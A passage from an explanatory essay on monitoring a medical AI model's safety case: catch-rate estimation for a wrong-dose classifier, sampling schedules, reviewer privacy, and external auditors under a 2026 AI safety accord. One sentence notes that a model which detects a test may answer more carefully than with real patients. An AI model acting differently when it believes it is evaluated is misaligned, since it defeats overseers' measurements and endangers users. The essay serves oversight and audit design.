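Relabeling can't separate case B from case C, because the reviewers are looking for wrong doses and both cases have 300. Telling them apart requires broader measurement, with reviewers checking for a different failure, such as the assistant not sending someone to a hospital. The classifier's scores won't help much with that, since they measure something else.

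Reviewers can distinguish the two cases with less reading if they sample conversations by subject. Suppose 50,000 conversations a month mention symptoms, and these include all the overlooked emergencies. A random 5,000 of them would contain about 45 overlooked emergencies in case B and 20 in case C, and samples would rarely vary enough for reviewers to confuse the two. To find as many by sampling from the whole million, reviewers would have to read 100,000 conversations.

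This works only if somebody has already thought of overlooked emergencies. Otherwise the company has to rely on reviewers who read ordinary conversations and ask whether anything in the answer could hurt someone. A uniform sample of 10,000 conversations is large enough for this. In the first month it would contain only about two overlooked emergencies on average, too few to measure a trend, but it would have an 86% chance of containing at least one. An alert reader needs only one to notice a danger missing from the safety case, and the company can then search for more.

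Any new count can become a target too, so the company should not use the wider reading to set staff bonuses or train the model.

### When to reopen the safety case

Here is one possible schedule for this assistant. The cutoffs are illustrative, and a company would have to choose its own based on how serious the harm is.

| What to check | How often | Who checks | What reopens the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
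| Run the classifier on 500 conversations that people have already labeled as wrong doses | Weekly, and before any update to the classifier | The company's safety team | It used to catch 400 and now catches fewer than 375 |
| Relabel a weighted sample of the conversations it passed | Monthly | Reviewers who don't answer to the product team, with an outsider rechecking some of their labels | The estimated catch rate is below 70%, or a wrong dose turns up in the low band |
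| Read 5,000 conversations about symptoms | Monthly, and after each major update to the assistant | Doctors or nurses from outside the company | They find more than 30 overlooked emergencies, which implies more than 300 in all |
| Read a uniform sample for any kind of harm | Monthly | People who don't know which harms the company counts | They find a serious kind of harm that the safety case doesn't cover |
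| Compare complaints and reported injuries with the indicators | Whenever one arrives | The safety team, with copies to an outside auditor | Someone comes to serious harm while every indicator is within its threshold |

The weekly test takes little effort and would reveal case A within days if a software update had caused it. It would miss case A if a change in users had caused it, because the 500 conversations stay the same. The classifier's developers shouldn't see those conversations, because they could then train it to catch only those.

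The last row follows an idea from Ratiu and colleagues, who suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a car crashes and none of the indicators attached to the detailed claims gave a warning, the set of indicators was inadequate, whatever caused the crash. The drawback is that this check finds the problem only after somebody has been hurt.

Monthly checks are worthwhile even though the product already has a weekly test, because in case B the assistant overlooks 250 more emergencies every month. If the doctors checked only once a quarter, it could overlook up to 750 extra emergencies before anybody noticed. Ratiu and colleagues make a similar point about vehicles, where the time available to respond depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has grown.

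The company can reopen the safety case without necessarily switching the assistant off. In case A it could repair the classifier, or keep it and lower the threshold to 264, which is 48% of 550. The reported 240 would still narrowly pass. In case B it should act faster, perhaps by making the assistant give an emergency number whenever someone mentions certain symptoms, while engineers work on the training. In case C it can leave the assistant alone, and it now has decent evidence that the assistant has improved.

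### Who gets to read the conversations

All of this requires people to read what users told the assistant about their health. Weighted sampling makes the intrusion worse, because high-scoring conversations are more likely than the average conversation to involve overdoses, pregnancies or sick children.

Removing names and addresses helps, but reviewers can't remove everything. A dose that is right for an adult could poison a toddler, so anyone judging the answer needs the patient's age and probably weight. The company could have outside reviewers work on the company's computers and take away only their labels and totals. It could also tell users plainly that people may read a small share of conversations, though some users would then stop mentioning the details that make the answers safe.

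Someone outside the company should choose which conversations to read, and choose them from a complete list. An auditor can check the length of the list against the usage data used to bill customers.

Even so, the company will be unable to sample some conversations. Suppose contracts with business customers forbid it to keep logs of 200,000 of the million conversations. The sample can then come only from the other 800,000, and if the customers are clinics, the missing fifth may be the riskiest. The company should publish the number of excluded conversations next to the figure. It can also run conversations with invented patients through the same version of the assistant, but a model that detects a test may answer more carefully than it would with a real patient.

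Deleting old logs protects users but can undermine the audit. If the company erases conversations after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a quarter can't reread most of them. As one compromise, the company could draw the auditor's sample before the deletion date and keep only those conversations, under stricter access rules than the rest.

### The White House accord's auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Donald Trump on the safety of advanced AI, promising to bring in outsiders. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes the accord as a single page with no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

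Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has agreed that by December 31, 2026, it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, the auditors may at first have no standards to audit against.

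The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's text, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Under that wording, auditors would mainly check whether the figures are true. An auditor who measured the classifier's catch rate and found 48% where the company had assumed 80% would have discovered case A, but one who only confirmed that the classifier was switched on and that staff read its reports would have missed even that.

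Case B could pass either audit. The classifier catches 80% of wrong doses, as intended, and the count really has fallen, so an auditor could approve every control even in a month when overlooked emergencies had more than doubled. The accord asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, but it doesn't name bad medical advice. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the monitoring covers the named areas well enough, which would test part of the assumption that the figures represent the risk.

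Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. If an auditor agrees to a narrow scope, customers may mistake a favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would presumably gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. The factories' auditors in Gujarat were also nominally independent, and they reported what the factories wanted.

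The accord also doesn't specify how often to repeat an assessment. Desai mentions a new private scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. This is much better than a single visit, but would still be too slow for the overlooked emergencies in case B.

The companies could commission broader audits than the accord requires. According to the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could include looking for harms that a company doesn't count, but a company would also keep its promise if it hired an auditor only to check its existing controls.
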